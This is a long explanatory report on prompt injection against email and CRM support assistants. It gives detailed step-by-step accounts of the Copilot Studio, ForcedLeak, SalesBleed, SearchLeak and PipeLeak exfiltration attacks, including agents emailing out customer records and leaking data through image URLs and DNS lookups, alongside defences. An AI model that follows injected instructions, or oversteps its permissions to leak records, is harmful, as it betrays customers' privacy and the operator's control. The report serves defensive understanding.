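# Customer-service AI assistants that draft replies to email: the risks of untrusted messages and the designs that reduce them

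## How a support assistant turns an incoming email into a draft reply

A support assistant is software that uses a large language model to draft replies to customers' messages. A large language model is a program that computes which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text, and it writes by repeating that step. Some support assistants also look up the customer's records, cancel orders or send the reply themselves. Help-desk companies such as Zendesk and Gorgias sell ready-made assistants, and a firm can also build one from general office software.

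Anyone can write to a support address, so anyone can give the model text to read. Some of that text may steer the model into changing the draft, revealing another customer's data or triggering an action the company never intended. Security researchers call this prompt injection. How much harm it can do depends on what the model can look up and whether a person or the software sends the reply.

### A late order

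In a hypothetical example, a small online shop sells bicycle lamps and has two employees answering email. A customer, Nora Lind, writes on a Friday to ask what happened to order 1182, which the shop had promised for Tuesday. The shop uses a draft-only assistant, meaning the assistant's text reaches a customer only after an employee sends it.

Her message arrives in a shared mailbox, which starts an automatic sequence. Microsoft has outlined such a sequence for Power Automate, its tool for linking office programs. The flow first finds the customer in the CRM (customer relationship management system), the company's database of customers, enquiries and past contacts. It then converts the message to plain text, has an AI model pick out the product and quantity, and fetches that customer's price from the company's records. The lamp shop's version looks up the "From" address in the CRM and finds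 Nora's entry.

Most email is sent as HTML, the markup language of web pages, but the model needs only the words. Microsoft's training exercise *Use GPT in a Power Automate cloud flow* puts a step called "Html to text" between the new email and the model. The converted text can differ from the message the employee sees in a mail program. If a sender sets a sentence in white type on a white background, the employee can't see it, but a simple converter discards the colour and keeps the sentence. In October 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that Barracuda, an email security company, had found attackers hiding instructions for AI assistants in HTML comments, in text that styling makes invisible, in Base64 (an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits) and with zero-width characters. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

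Next, the system collects the information it needs for a good answer. For Nora, that means her order record, which ordinary program code can fetch by order number, and the shop's articles on late parcels and refunds, which the system has to search for. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in live use that searches in several stages. It combines a search for matching words with a search for matching meaning, so that a question about a "late parcel" can also find an article headed "delivery delays". Reciprocal rank fusion then merges the two rankings. Each article gets a fraction for its place in each list, with a larger fraction for a higher place, and the sum determines its new position. Another model then compares the question with each of the top articles and sorts them again. The system also uses fixed business rules and the customer fields that the assistant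 has permission to see.

Commercial products draw on similar material. According to Zendesk's help page *About auto assist*, its product drafts replies for support staff using procedures that the company has set up, then help-centre articles. If it finds neither, it uses similar tickets (records of individual enquiries) that staff have already solved. It also uses the conversation so far, including the staff's internal notes.

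The system now joins all of this into one text, the prompt. For Nora's email it might run as follows.

| Place in the prompt | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions: be polite, rely only on the policies supplied, never disclose other customers' data | The shop |
| 2 | Articles on late parcels and refunds | The shop |
| 3 | Record of order 1182: items, delivery address, delivery note, last scan of the parcel | The shop's database, with some fields that Nora typed at the checkout |
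| 4 | Text of the email | The sender |
| 5 | Closing request: draft a reply to this email | The shop |

Real templates look much like this. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of a tool for answering email on a phone, includes its prompts in an appendix. The developers' instructions come before and after a line where the program inserts the sender's name and the text of the email, between quotation marks, so the prompt mixes a stranger's words with the developers' instructions.

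The model generates a draft from the prompt. The draft contains an apology, says that the carrier last scanned the parcel at a depot on Wednesday, and offers a refund if the lamp has not come by Monday. It then appears on an employee's screen. In Zendesk's product, it replaces the box where the employee would otherwise type. In Microsoft's *Use your prompt in Power Automate*, the reviewer opens an approval request, edits the text if needed, chooses a response and confirms, and the flow then passes on the accepted text. The lamp shop's employee changes a word and clicks to send the reply, and the mail server delivers it to Nora.

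### The same email with one more sentence

Suppose the email also ends with a sentence telling the assistant to include another named customer's delivery address in its reply. This sentence goes through receipt and conversion like any other. It enters the prompt at place 4, after the shop's standing instructions and just before the shop's closing request, and it resembles both grammatically because all three tell the assistant what to write.

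The sender gets the address only if the model follows the sentence and can access the address. In the sequence above, program code fetched Nora's record before the model ran. No other customer's address is in the prompt, so a model that complied could at worst make one up. But many assistants give the model tools, which are functions it can call itself, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending an email. If the lamp shop's lookup tool accepts any name or order number, the model can call it with the other customer's name. The result is then added to the prompt, and the draft can include the address. Retrieving old tickets may also expose the address, since a solved ticket can contain the details of the customer who opened it.

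Such a sentence can appear in any text that an outsider can write or alter, which security engineers call untrusted content. In a support system, this includes the email itself, its subject line and attachments, the quoted thread below a reply, and form fields like the delivery note at place 3.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow the text's author instead of the system's operator. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, abandoned a translation task because the passage contained a different instruction. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were already building products by adding users' text to their own prompts. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, then described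 the indirect form, in which the hostile text is inside material that the model processes for someone else, and listed email as one way to deliver it.

By that definition the added sentence is an indirect injection, because the shop operates the assistant and the email is material the assistant works on. But usage varies. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) is a benchmark that tests service agents against customers who try to talk them into undue concessions. It classes whatever the customer writes in the conversation as direct and keeps "indirect" for retrieved documents and tool output. This difference matters when comparing figures from different studies.

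### Why the model has no reliable marker

The shop's software has an exact record of which characters in the prompt came from the sender, because it pasted them in. It can pass some of this information to the model through role tags, which mark parts of the prompt as the operator's instructions, the user's message or the output of a tool. Model providers train models to give the operator's instructions precedence. This makes a model more likely to follow the operator over the sender but doesn't guarantee it, because the model computes each token from the whole prompt, and the tags are only one influence on the result.

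Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role tags affect several models internally. They trained small classifiers to recognise a role from a model's internal activations, using identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The classifiers then assigned text that sounded like a user to the user role even when it was tagged as tool output. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the classifiers measured the least to 70% where they measured the most.

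Whether better training could remove the problem entirely is a theoretical question. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, answer no for models that process trusted and untrusted text in one shared stream. A model turns every token into a list of numbers, and the word "send" becomes the same list whether the shop or a stranger wrote it. Suppose that a detector must tell from the model's internal numbers alone whether a piece of text was trusted, and that both cases are equally common. The lowest error rate that any detector could reach is

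½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the numbers for trusted and untrusted text lie, from 0 (the two distributions are identical) to 1 (they never overlap). At a TV of 0.98, the best possible detector would still be wrong once in a hundred times, and an attacker can go looking for just those cases.

Pant and colleagues prove less than their title suggests. The overlap is obvious for single words, but a model works with words in context, where position and tags leave traces. They assume the overlap also exists there, without deriving it. Their result also covers only perfect prevention, so it leaves open how rare successful attacks might become. The paper is more useful for identifying designs the result does not cover, such as systems in which something outside the model decides which tools may run.

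### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. If the lamp shop's website built its queries by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed into the "email address" field, a visitor could type characters that end the address and begin a second command, and the database would run it. In both the query and the assistant's prompt, a developer has joined trusted and untrusted text into one string.

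Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection in databases. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database treats that text as data whatever characters it contains. In September 2022 Willison hoped for a similar call to language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. An OpenAI model of the time already had two such slots, but injections placed in the data slot still worked. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, written four days after he coined the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) said he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea" how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the existing architecture.

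In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argued that engineers who know SQL injection will expect a similar cure for prompt injection and build as if they had one. Database engines already handle commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. In a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so training it to favour instructions, or marking the data for it, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but he argues that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, which is a judgement about present models and not a proof.

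The lamp shop example supports his warning for a further reason. Even if someone invented a perfect parameterised prompt, Nora's email would still have to influence the reply, or the assistant could not answer her. Parameterised queries also don't control who may see which data. A website that fetches order 1183 for anyone who types that number can be free of SQL injection flaws and still show people other customers' orders.

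David C's own suggestion, to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", fits this better. In the classic confused-deputy problem, a program with wide privileges makes a privileged request on behalf of someone who lacks them. The assistant can look up every order and Nora can look up only hers, so an email that steers the assistant can make it look up orders that Nora cannot. The model should therefore have no more privileges than a party while it processes that party's text, a rule David C credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the added sentence could still spoil the draft, but the lookup of the other customer's record would fail.

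### A stranger who is entitled to ask

An assistant that summarises web pages can avoid much of the risk by never acting on requests it finds in them, since a web page has no authority to make any. This crude policy would make a support assistant useless, because people write to it to request things. Nora's question is a request, and so is a message from a customer who has moved house and wants a parcel sent to the new address. A thief who has obtained the order number could send that message in the same words.

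*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) states this point formally: "A message is not inherently an instruction or data." Each message has an instruction component (the behaviour it asks for) and a data component (the content the model processes without acting on it), and both depend on the context. An email asking for project details is something to report if the operator has asked for a summary of the inbox, but in another context the same email is an instruction to share them. Barracuda's advice to treat all external content as data and keep it separate from instructions is sound and deals with the sentence in white type, but it does not cover what the shop should do about the new address.

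A support assistant therefore has to treat requests as claims to check. In her first email, Nora claims that she is Nora Lind, that order 1182 is hers and that it is late. The carrier's data can confirm the delay, and the order record can confirm that the order is Nora Lind's. The only evidence of her identity is the "From" line, which a sender can forge if the receiving mail server does not verify it, so a cautious shop would want more evidence before changing a delivery address. The added sentence implies that the sender is allowed to have another customer's address, and nothing in the shop's records supports that. The shop can refuse without knowing whether the sentence was an attack or just an odd question.

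The check does little good, however, if the model that processed the email also performs the check, because the email can influence that too. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary program code that gives the same answer however persuasive the text is. Such code can compare an order number with an account, but the shop still needs evidence and judgement to assess claims such as whether a lamp really arrived broken.

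### From suggested wording to automatic sending

Products differ in how much they do before an employee sees anything. Webex's contact-centre software takes a cautious approach, in which the employee copies the suggested wording into an email draft by hand. Other products prepare the draft for the employee to approve, as at the lamp shop. Google Workspace lists an add-on of this type for shops that run on Shopify, a platform for online stores. It detects what the customer wants, pulls up the order, drafts a reply and recommends a next step. Its vendor says it sends nothing until a person confirms.

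In mixed arrangements, an employee still approves the reply, but the assistant takes some other actions on its own. Webex distinguishes "moderated" actions, for which the employee must press a button, from "unmoderated" ones, which run at once and produce a notification. Zendesk (2026) introduced the same option in February. An administrator can mark actions as pre-approved, and the assistant then carries them out without asking. Zendesk's standard example is checking an order's status in Shopify, but the actions that a firm defines for itself can also change records in its internal systems. Zendesk warns of "some risk" in its announcement. An assistant that cannot send replies without approval may therefore have queried or altered a database before anyone reads the draft.

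An autonomous assistant sends replies or takes other actions without an employee's approval. Until the summer of 2025, Zendesk's automatic answers to email only suggested a few help articles. A change that Zendesk (2025) announced at the end of July made them complete, personalised replies based on the help centre's content. The assistant in Gorgias' *AI Agent explained* answers email by itself, uses the shop's Shopify data and, where the merchant allows, cancels orders, processes returns and changes shipping addresses. It hands a conversation to staff when it cannot answer confidently, when the topic is sensitive or when the shopper seems frustrated. A polite email with an injected instruction may meet none of these conditions, although merchants can add rules of their own.

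Whether an assistant can send replies without review is a separate setting from what data it can read. An assistant that only drafts replies but can search the whole CRM has far more private information to reveal than one that sends replies unsupervised but draws only on public help articles. The safeguard in the first case is a busy employee who reviews each draft before it is sent.

### The lethal trifecta

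*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. The third, an outbound channel, is any path by which data can leave the system, such as a reply, an added recipient, a link that someone clicks or an image that a program fetches from an outside server. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an attack until it gets through.

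A lamp shop with a free lookup tool has all three: private data in the order records, untrusted content in every incoming email, and an outbound channel in the reply. The customer-service agent in the first demonstrated theft of CRM records by email, built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, had all three too. The employee who approves drafts controls only the reply. If the assistant can also call outside services, or if the help desk loads images while it displays a draft, data can leave before the employee approves or rejects the draft.

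The trifecta identifies the risk of data theft but not of other damage. An assistant with no outbound channel could still follow instructions in an email to cancel an order or issue a refund.

According to Willison, vendors fixed almost all the flaws on his list, usually by closing the outbound channel. A support desk can only partly do this. It can strip links and images from drafts and forbid added recipients, but it must reply to the person who wrote, and in an attack that person is the attacker. It also can't stop strangers from writing. A redesign of the shop's inbox therefore has to begin by limiting the private data the assistant can look up while handling Nora's email.

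## The Copilot Studio demonstration: a customer-service agent that emailed out customer records

In early 2025, researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents, tested an agent that could look up any customer while it handled a stranger's email. They had built it themselves in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents by writing instructions in plain English and picking functions from menus. When the researchers emailed the agent as an outsider would, it sent customer records back to them without any employee seeing or approving anything.

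### McKinsey's agent and the replica

Microsoft had already promoted this kind of agent. At its 2024 Build conference, Microsoft (2024) invited developers to imagine one that reacts to an arriving email and looks up the sender's details. That October, Microsoft's *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before* named the consulting firm McKinsey & Company among the organisations building autonomous agents. A longer post by Microsoft (2024) described McKinsey's pilot agent for taking on new clients and said it could cut lead time by 90% and administrative work by 30%. The same post listed prompt injection among the risks that Microsoft's protections were meant to mitigate.

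Microsoft also released a video of the agent. According to the first part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the agent monitored an inbox for customer requests. For each request, it looked up the customer's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that consultant the request with the relevant background. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) describes the agent as answering customers itself, but in Zenity's account it only passed their requests to staff, so it never needed to send mail outside the company.

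The researchers built a simplified version that worked the same way. A trigger started the agent whenever an email arrived in the support inbox, regardless of who sent it. A file called "Customer Support Account Owners.csv" listed the employee responsible for each customer account. The agent had tools to fetch records from Salesforce, a widely used CRM, and to send email. The researchers also wrote detailed instructions for routing requests and checked that the agent followed them before attacking it.

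### The attack, email by email

A Copilot Studio trigger delivers each event to the agent as a message. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the message can contain both information about the event and instructions from the agent's maker, which the agent follows along with its general instructions. With an email trigger, a stranger's text can therefore reach the model in the same message as some of its instructions. The model then plans which tools to call and what to enter in their fields. Zenity's emails are a counterexample to Microsoft's statement on the same page that agents "only act based on their author's design and instructions".

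The researchers first emailed the agent an instruction to reply with the names of its knowledge sources (the files and sites it can search). The agent replied with the name of the account owners' file. This worked because the trigger ran on mail from any address and the mail tool sent to whatever address the model supplied.

A slightly altered email then made the agent list its tools, using the same two permissions. The list included the Salesforce lookup, the mail tool and UniversalSearchTool, an internal function that Copilot Studio agents use to search their knowledge sources. The researchers had not added UniversalSearchTool themselves. Neither reply contained customer data, but an attacker who knows what the file and the tools are called can ask for them by name. Microsoft's security researchers treat such probing as a distinct stage of an attack. In one Microsoft (2026) scenario, an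 attacker asks a public support chatbot about its abilities before extracting customer information from it.

Next, the researchers asked the agent for the contents of the file. To route an enquiry, the agent needed only the row for that customer's account. But it had permission to search the file, and nothing confined it to that row or stopped it from copying the rest into an email. Seconds later, the whole file, about 10 rows, arrived in the attacker's inbox. The second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* claims that an agent can leak about 100 rows in a single message, although the post shows no test with a file of that size.

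The last email told the agent to fetch customer records with the Salesforce tool and send them to the attacker. This was possible because the agent could look up records of customers who had nothing to do with the email. Zenity Labs describes the result as the company's entire CRM, but also says that the reply held dozens of records, as many as fitted into one email. The whole attack was zero-click, meaning the victim didn't have to open, click or approve anything.

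### Whose access the agent used

A company would normally let a customer see only that customer's own record. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, an event trigger can log in only with the account of the agent's maker, the employee who built it. If the agent is to run without people, every action that requires a login must use the maker's credentials too. A stranger's email to such an agent can therefore set off searches with the maker's access rights. This violates David C's rule that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing.

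Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* notes that makers see a warning before they publish that these credentials may let "users" of the agent reach data they shouldn't. A maker could easily take "users" to mean colleagues, but with a trigger on a public inbox it includes anyone who can send an email.

Microsoft's February 2026 list of ten common mistakes in setting up Copilot Studio agents (Microsoft, 2026) includes two that closely match the replica. The first is letting an agent decide at run time whom to email and what to write, because an injected instruction can then make it send data out. The second is running an agent on its maker's credentials, which Microsoft says bypasses the principle of least privilege (giving a system only the data and tools that its present task needs). Microsoft advises against using such credentials in live agents, yet its documentation requires them for agents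 that act on incoming email. A maker can still reduce the risk by connecting the agent through an account with very limited rights.

### The fix and the argument about rewording

Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. According to Zenity's timeline, Microsoft acknowledged the report a week later, confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. The next day, Zenity found that its attack emails no longer worked. On 28 April, Microsoft awarded an $8,000 bounty and rated the flaw critical, listing its impact as information disclosure.

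Microsoft did not tell Zenity what it had changed. The researchers concluded from their own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a model that examines incoming text and blocks whatever looks like prompt injection before the agent receives it. If they are right, Microsoft made the four emails harder to get to the agent but did not change the agent's permissions. The documentation supports that reading as far as credentials go, since triggers still run on the maker's account.

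Zenity Labs argued that rewording an attack would defeat such a fix. A classifier has to recognise an attack from its text, and an attacker can make the same request in another language or tone, or hide it in a harmless topic. The researchers compared the fix to adding one more malware sample to a deny list, which does not solve the wider malware problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a deny list matches only known samples, while a trained classifier can also catch wording it has not seen before. The post also gives no example of a reworded email getting past the fix. Measuring how well filters withstand attackers who keep revising their text requires larger tests, such as the public LLMail-Inject competition.

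Later findings suggest that the April fix left Copilot Studio agents open to similar attacks. In December 2025, Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* described a test agent that disclosed several customers' records after a simple prompt injection. Tenable also sells security products, and it used a different agent, so its test does not show whether Zenity's emails would have worked again if reworded. A month later, the public catalogue of software flaws listed a weakness in Copilot Studio that, according to stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), let an attacker view sensitive information without logging in. In April 2026, CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* reported that another firm, Capsule Security, had put hostile instructions into a Copilot Studio agent through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's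 document-sharing service.

Microsoft now also offers a check before each step the agent takes. Copilot Studio sends the planned action, its parameters and the context of the triggering email to Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, which allows or blocks the step. In Microsoft's example from January 2026, which is close to Zenity's replica, an agent processes every message to an invoice address and has a CRM tool, a mail tool and a file of finance policies. A stranger emails the agent instructions to search for unrelated sensitive information and mail the results back. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never reads the file.

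A check at this point has more evidence to use than a filter on incoming text, because an attacker can disguise an email's wording more easily than hide that the agent is about to search for something unrelated to invoices. But Defender still has to classify actions as suspicious or not, and Microsoft gives no figure for how often it gets this wrong. Firms can connect another company's monitoring service instead. Copilot Studio then shares prompts, chat history and tool inputs with that service, and Microsoft does not let firms limit what is shared. For a support desk, the shared data would include customers' messages.

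### How much the demonstration proves

No customer lost any data. The CRM behind the replica was a Salesforce sandbox, a separate environment for testing, and Mitchell notes that the attack may not have exposed any real records. Zenity did not attack McKinsey's system. Its posts base their description of the original on Microsoft's promotional video, which is poor evidence of which senders the inbox accepts, which recipients the mail tool allows or how much the database returns. Zenity's statement that McKinsey let any email trigger its agent may be correct, but testing a replica can't establish that.

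The posts also don't report how many attempts each step took. They show that the attack could work on Copilot Studio in early 2025, but not how reliably it worked.

Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming readers. Its *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* advertises a product, developed in collaboration with Microsoft, that intercepts the tool calls of Copilot Studio agents. On that page, Zenity calls the agent in the demonstration "misconfigured", but in its research posts it maintains that agents are unsafe even when their makers build them correctly. Each description fits part of the replica. Zenity's researchers chose to accept mail from everyone and to let the model pick the recipient, which a more careful maker could have avoided, but the platform requires the maker's credentials.

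Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an article on a site for administrators of Microsoft's office software, gives a useful sceptical reading of the demonstration. Its author is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many exaggerate to promote the company behind them, but he took this one seriously because Microsoft's security team had. He accepted that the fix stopped the attack as described and agreed with Zenity that attackers would find other wordings. He also doubted that a company would notice the theft in its logs, since there might be only one message full of customer records among countless ordinary ones. Even so, he thought banning Copilot Studio would be an overreaction. He preferred to let only a limited group build agents and to have someone review each agent before publication.

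That article offers a second opinion without an independent test. It relies on Microsoft's response, and the details of that response come from Zenity. *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, SecurityWeek's report from the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, also attributes the news of the patch to Zenity. It quotes Google and Salesforce on related flaws, but not Microsoft. Microsoft's own invoice example is better support, because in it the company describes the same mechanism as a realistic threat to its product.

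The evidence on how many companies are exposed is much weaker. SecurityWeek reports that more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents engage with the internet, and Mitchell relays Zenity's warning that over 3,500 public-facing agents remain open to similar injections. An agent that outsiders can reach may still be unable to look up customer data or send it anywhere, and neither report gives the number of agents that can do both.

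### Restricting who can trigger the agent

Zenity's main practical advice is to specify exactly which addresses can trigger an agent that listens to an inbox. This works well for a mailbox with a few known correspondents, such as one that receives invoices from a dozen regular suppliers. But a public support address is meant to receive mail from people the company has never heard from. If the lamp shop accepted mail only from listed addresses, it would turn away anyone with a question before their first purchase, and would also turn away Nora if she wrote from her work account.

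The shop could let the agent handle mail only from addresses already in the CRM and leave other messages to its employees. That would reduce the number of possible attackers, but an attacker could still buy something to get into the CRM, forge a customer's address, or take over a customer's mailbox. Once such an email had triggered the agent, this restriction would not limit which records the agent fetched.

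Microsoft's documentation gives a milder version of Zenity's advice. It recommends using a trigger's parameters to narrow what activates it, and telling the agent how to handle the data it receives. The page warns about sensitive data but does not mention prompt injection. Makers who learn from examples may never think of restricting senders. Microsoft's beginner workshop, *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, teaches them to start an agent when a new email reaches a monitored inbox. In Matthew Devaney's *Copilot Studio*, an independent tutorial on agents that answer email, the trigger fields to fill in are the mailbox and folder, not the sender.

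Administrators can go further and forbid event triggers, and Microsoft lists preventing data theft as one reason to do so. A support desk that did this would have to give up agents that react to email automatically.

A company that has to accept email from anyone can still restrict the addresses its agent sends email to. Zenity's replica only had to forward requests to colleagues, so a mail tool limited to the company's addresses would have blocked all four replies to the attacker without affecting the agent's intended work. An assistant that answers customers cannot have that limit, and using program code to fix the reply address to the sender's does not help when the sender is the attacker. Microsoft also recommends human approval for high-risk operations, which would require an employee to approve the email after the Salesforce lookup and before it is sent.

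## ForcedLeak and PipeLeak: hostile text in Salesforce enquiry forms

An assistant that only employees can use is still exposed to strangers if employees ask it about text that strangers wrote. Two security firms demonstrated this on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. In September 2025 Noma Security published an attack it named ForcedLeak, and in April 2026 Capsule Security published another, PipeLeak. Both began with text submitted through a public enquiry form. ForcedLeak sent data out inside the web address of an image, while PipeLeak made the agent email it out.

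### Why an enquiry form is as risky as an inbox

Suppose the lamp shop adds a contact form to its website, with fields for a name, an email address and a message. Anyone can fill it in, and the message field accepts any text. The website saves each entry in the CRM. On Monday an employee asks the assistant to summarise the weekend's enquiries, and the software copies the messages into the prompt, as it did with Nora's email.

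Salesforce calls its version of this form Web-to-Lead, a lead being a possible customer. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) gives website visitors and conference attendees as typical users. The main difference from email is the delay. Zenity's replica acted on a hostile email within seconds, whereas a form entry can sit in the CRM for weeks until the agent reads it to answer an employee's question. By then it is one field among many in the company's own database, and the employee may not think of it as text from a stranger.

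Dataconomy (2025) likens the attack to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker submits program code through a web form and the code runs in the browser of the next person who views the entry. The comparison captures the delay between planting the text and its taking effect. But a website can prevent cross-site scripting by converting a few special characters so that the browser displays the code as text. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, which is also why the comparison with SQL injection failed.

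### From the description field to an employee's question

Noma's researchers first asked an Agentforce agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered, which they took as a sign that the agent had no firm limits on its subject matter. This is weak evidence, since a model can answer a harmless question and still refuse a harmful one, but it did suggest that nothing outside the model restricted the agent to sales work.

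Next they looked for a form field with enough room. The name, company and email address fields held at most 80 characters. The description field held 42,000, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. That is enough for several thousand words, so an attacker could write instructions with many steps.

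The researchers then wrote a question for the employee to ask. It read like a normal request to deal with a new lead, and it made the agent open the record and process the description. The agent followed both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions, one of which was to search the CRM for information about other leads.

Noma wrote both the form entry and the question, and adjusted the question until the attack worked. The test therefore shows that a routine request could trigger the attack, but not how often employees' own questions would. An attacker can't choose the question, although Noma argues that employees' questions about new leads are predictable.

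### How fetching an image sends data out

At this point the agent had the lead data, but its answer would go only to an employee. The attacker's text therefore also included instructions to put an image in the answer and write the data into the image's address.

A web address begins with the name of a server and can end with extra text for that server, such as a search term. When a browser displays an image, it sends the extra text to the server named in the image's address. If that text contains a customer's name and phone number, the server receives them and normally records them in its log, whether or not it sends back a picture. Browsers fetch images automatically, so the employee does not have to click anything. Noma rented a server from Amazon and set it to log every request and extract the data from the addresses.

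A website can defend against this by sending a content security policy with its pages, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. The browser won't contact a domain that isn't on the list. Salesforce used such a policy, so an image on just any server the attacker chose would not have worked, and Noma considered getting past the policy essential to the attack.

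The researchers found that Salesforce's list included my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. Willison notes that the entry covered every address under that domain. Anyone could buy the domain, for as little as $5 according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers registered it, and the lead data arrived in their server's logs. The browser had applied the policy correctly, because a content security policy identifies domains only by name, not by current owner.

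### What Salesforce fixed in September 2025

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July. Salesforce introduced its main fix on 8 September, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. Noma had a commercial interest in the flaw, having raised $100 million that year to sell protection for AI agents, but Salesforce also told Martin that it knew of the vulnerability and had released patches. Neither Martin nor The Hacker News reports that anyone used the flaw to steal data from a real company.

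The severity score of 9.4 deserves more caution. Dataconomy reports that Noma assigned it using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale that runs to 10. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* adds that the first rating was 9.1. A CVSS score reflects how easy and how damaging an attack would be, but it doesn't measure how many companies had connected an agent to the form.

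Salesforce fixed the flaw by taking back control of the expired domain, which dealt with one bad entry, and by enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs". Agents could no longer send output to web addresses outside that list, so the browser's policy was no longer the only barrier.

In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce describes the list of permitted domains as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so it was planning for form entries that would still sometimes steer the agent. Noma had blamed four weaknesses: the agent could search too widely, nobody cleaned the text strangers submitted, the list of permitted domains was too loose, and employees' questions were predictable. The fixes Salesforce announced deal with the domain list.

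Noma also advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious entries, because a patch to the agent doesn't delete text that an attacker has already saved in the CRM.

### Two ways around a list of trusted addresses

A list of trusted domains can fail even when the company keeps it up to date and no domain on it has expired. In SearchLeak, a flaw that the security firm Varonis found in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, the trusted domain belonged to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* (2026), the victim clicked a prepared link that told Copilot to search for certain data and put it in an image address. The address led to Bing's "Search by Image" feature, which the browser was allowed to contact and which would fetch any address it was given. Bing then requested the supposed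 image from the attacker's server, and that request included the data.

Zenity, the firm behind the Copilot Studio demonstration, found another way to attack Agentforce, called SalesBleed, and published it on 24 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes the attack, which started with the same Web-to-Lead form as ForcedLeak. It used the domain name system (DNS) to get data past the Trusted URLs check that Salesforce had introduced a year earlier.

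DNS is the internet's directory, which turns server names into numerical addresses. Before a program can contact a server by name, it has to look up the address, and a lookup for any name under the attacker's domain can reach a directory server that the attacker runs. If the name begins with a customer's company and the size of a deal, the attacker can read that information from the lookup, even if the program never contacts the named server.

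Zenity used its text to request company names and deal sizes. The firm says it could have requested anything the agent's record-search tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August. This account comes from Zenity, and the article includes no statement from Salesforce.

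### PipeLeak: the agent uses its own email tool

Capsule's PipeLeak attack began with a public lead form that accepted any text from people who had not logged in, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). CSO Online reports that an employee later asked the agent to review the lead, and the agent treated the instructions in the form as part of that task. It collected lead records with a function called GetLeadsInformation and emailed them to the attacker, without needing an image or an outside web address.

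The Trusted URLs list did not apply because the agent was using a mail tool that its makers had deliberately given it. Capsule says in VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) that the employee saw no sign that data had left the company.

An email can hold many more records than an image address, and Capsule found no cap on the volume. Its chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM". That claim goes further than the demonstration CSO Online describes, in which the agent took lead records in bulk. Leads are only one part of a CRM, and an agent's access to the rest depends on the tools and permissions the company has given it.

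Paz was also launching a product when Capsule published its findings. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that the company emerged from stealth at the same time, with $7 million in funding and a system that blocks unsafe agent actions before they complete.

### The dispute over human confirmation

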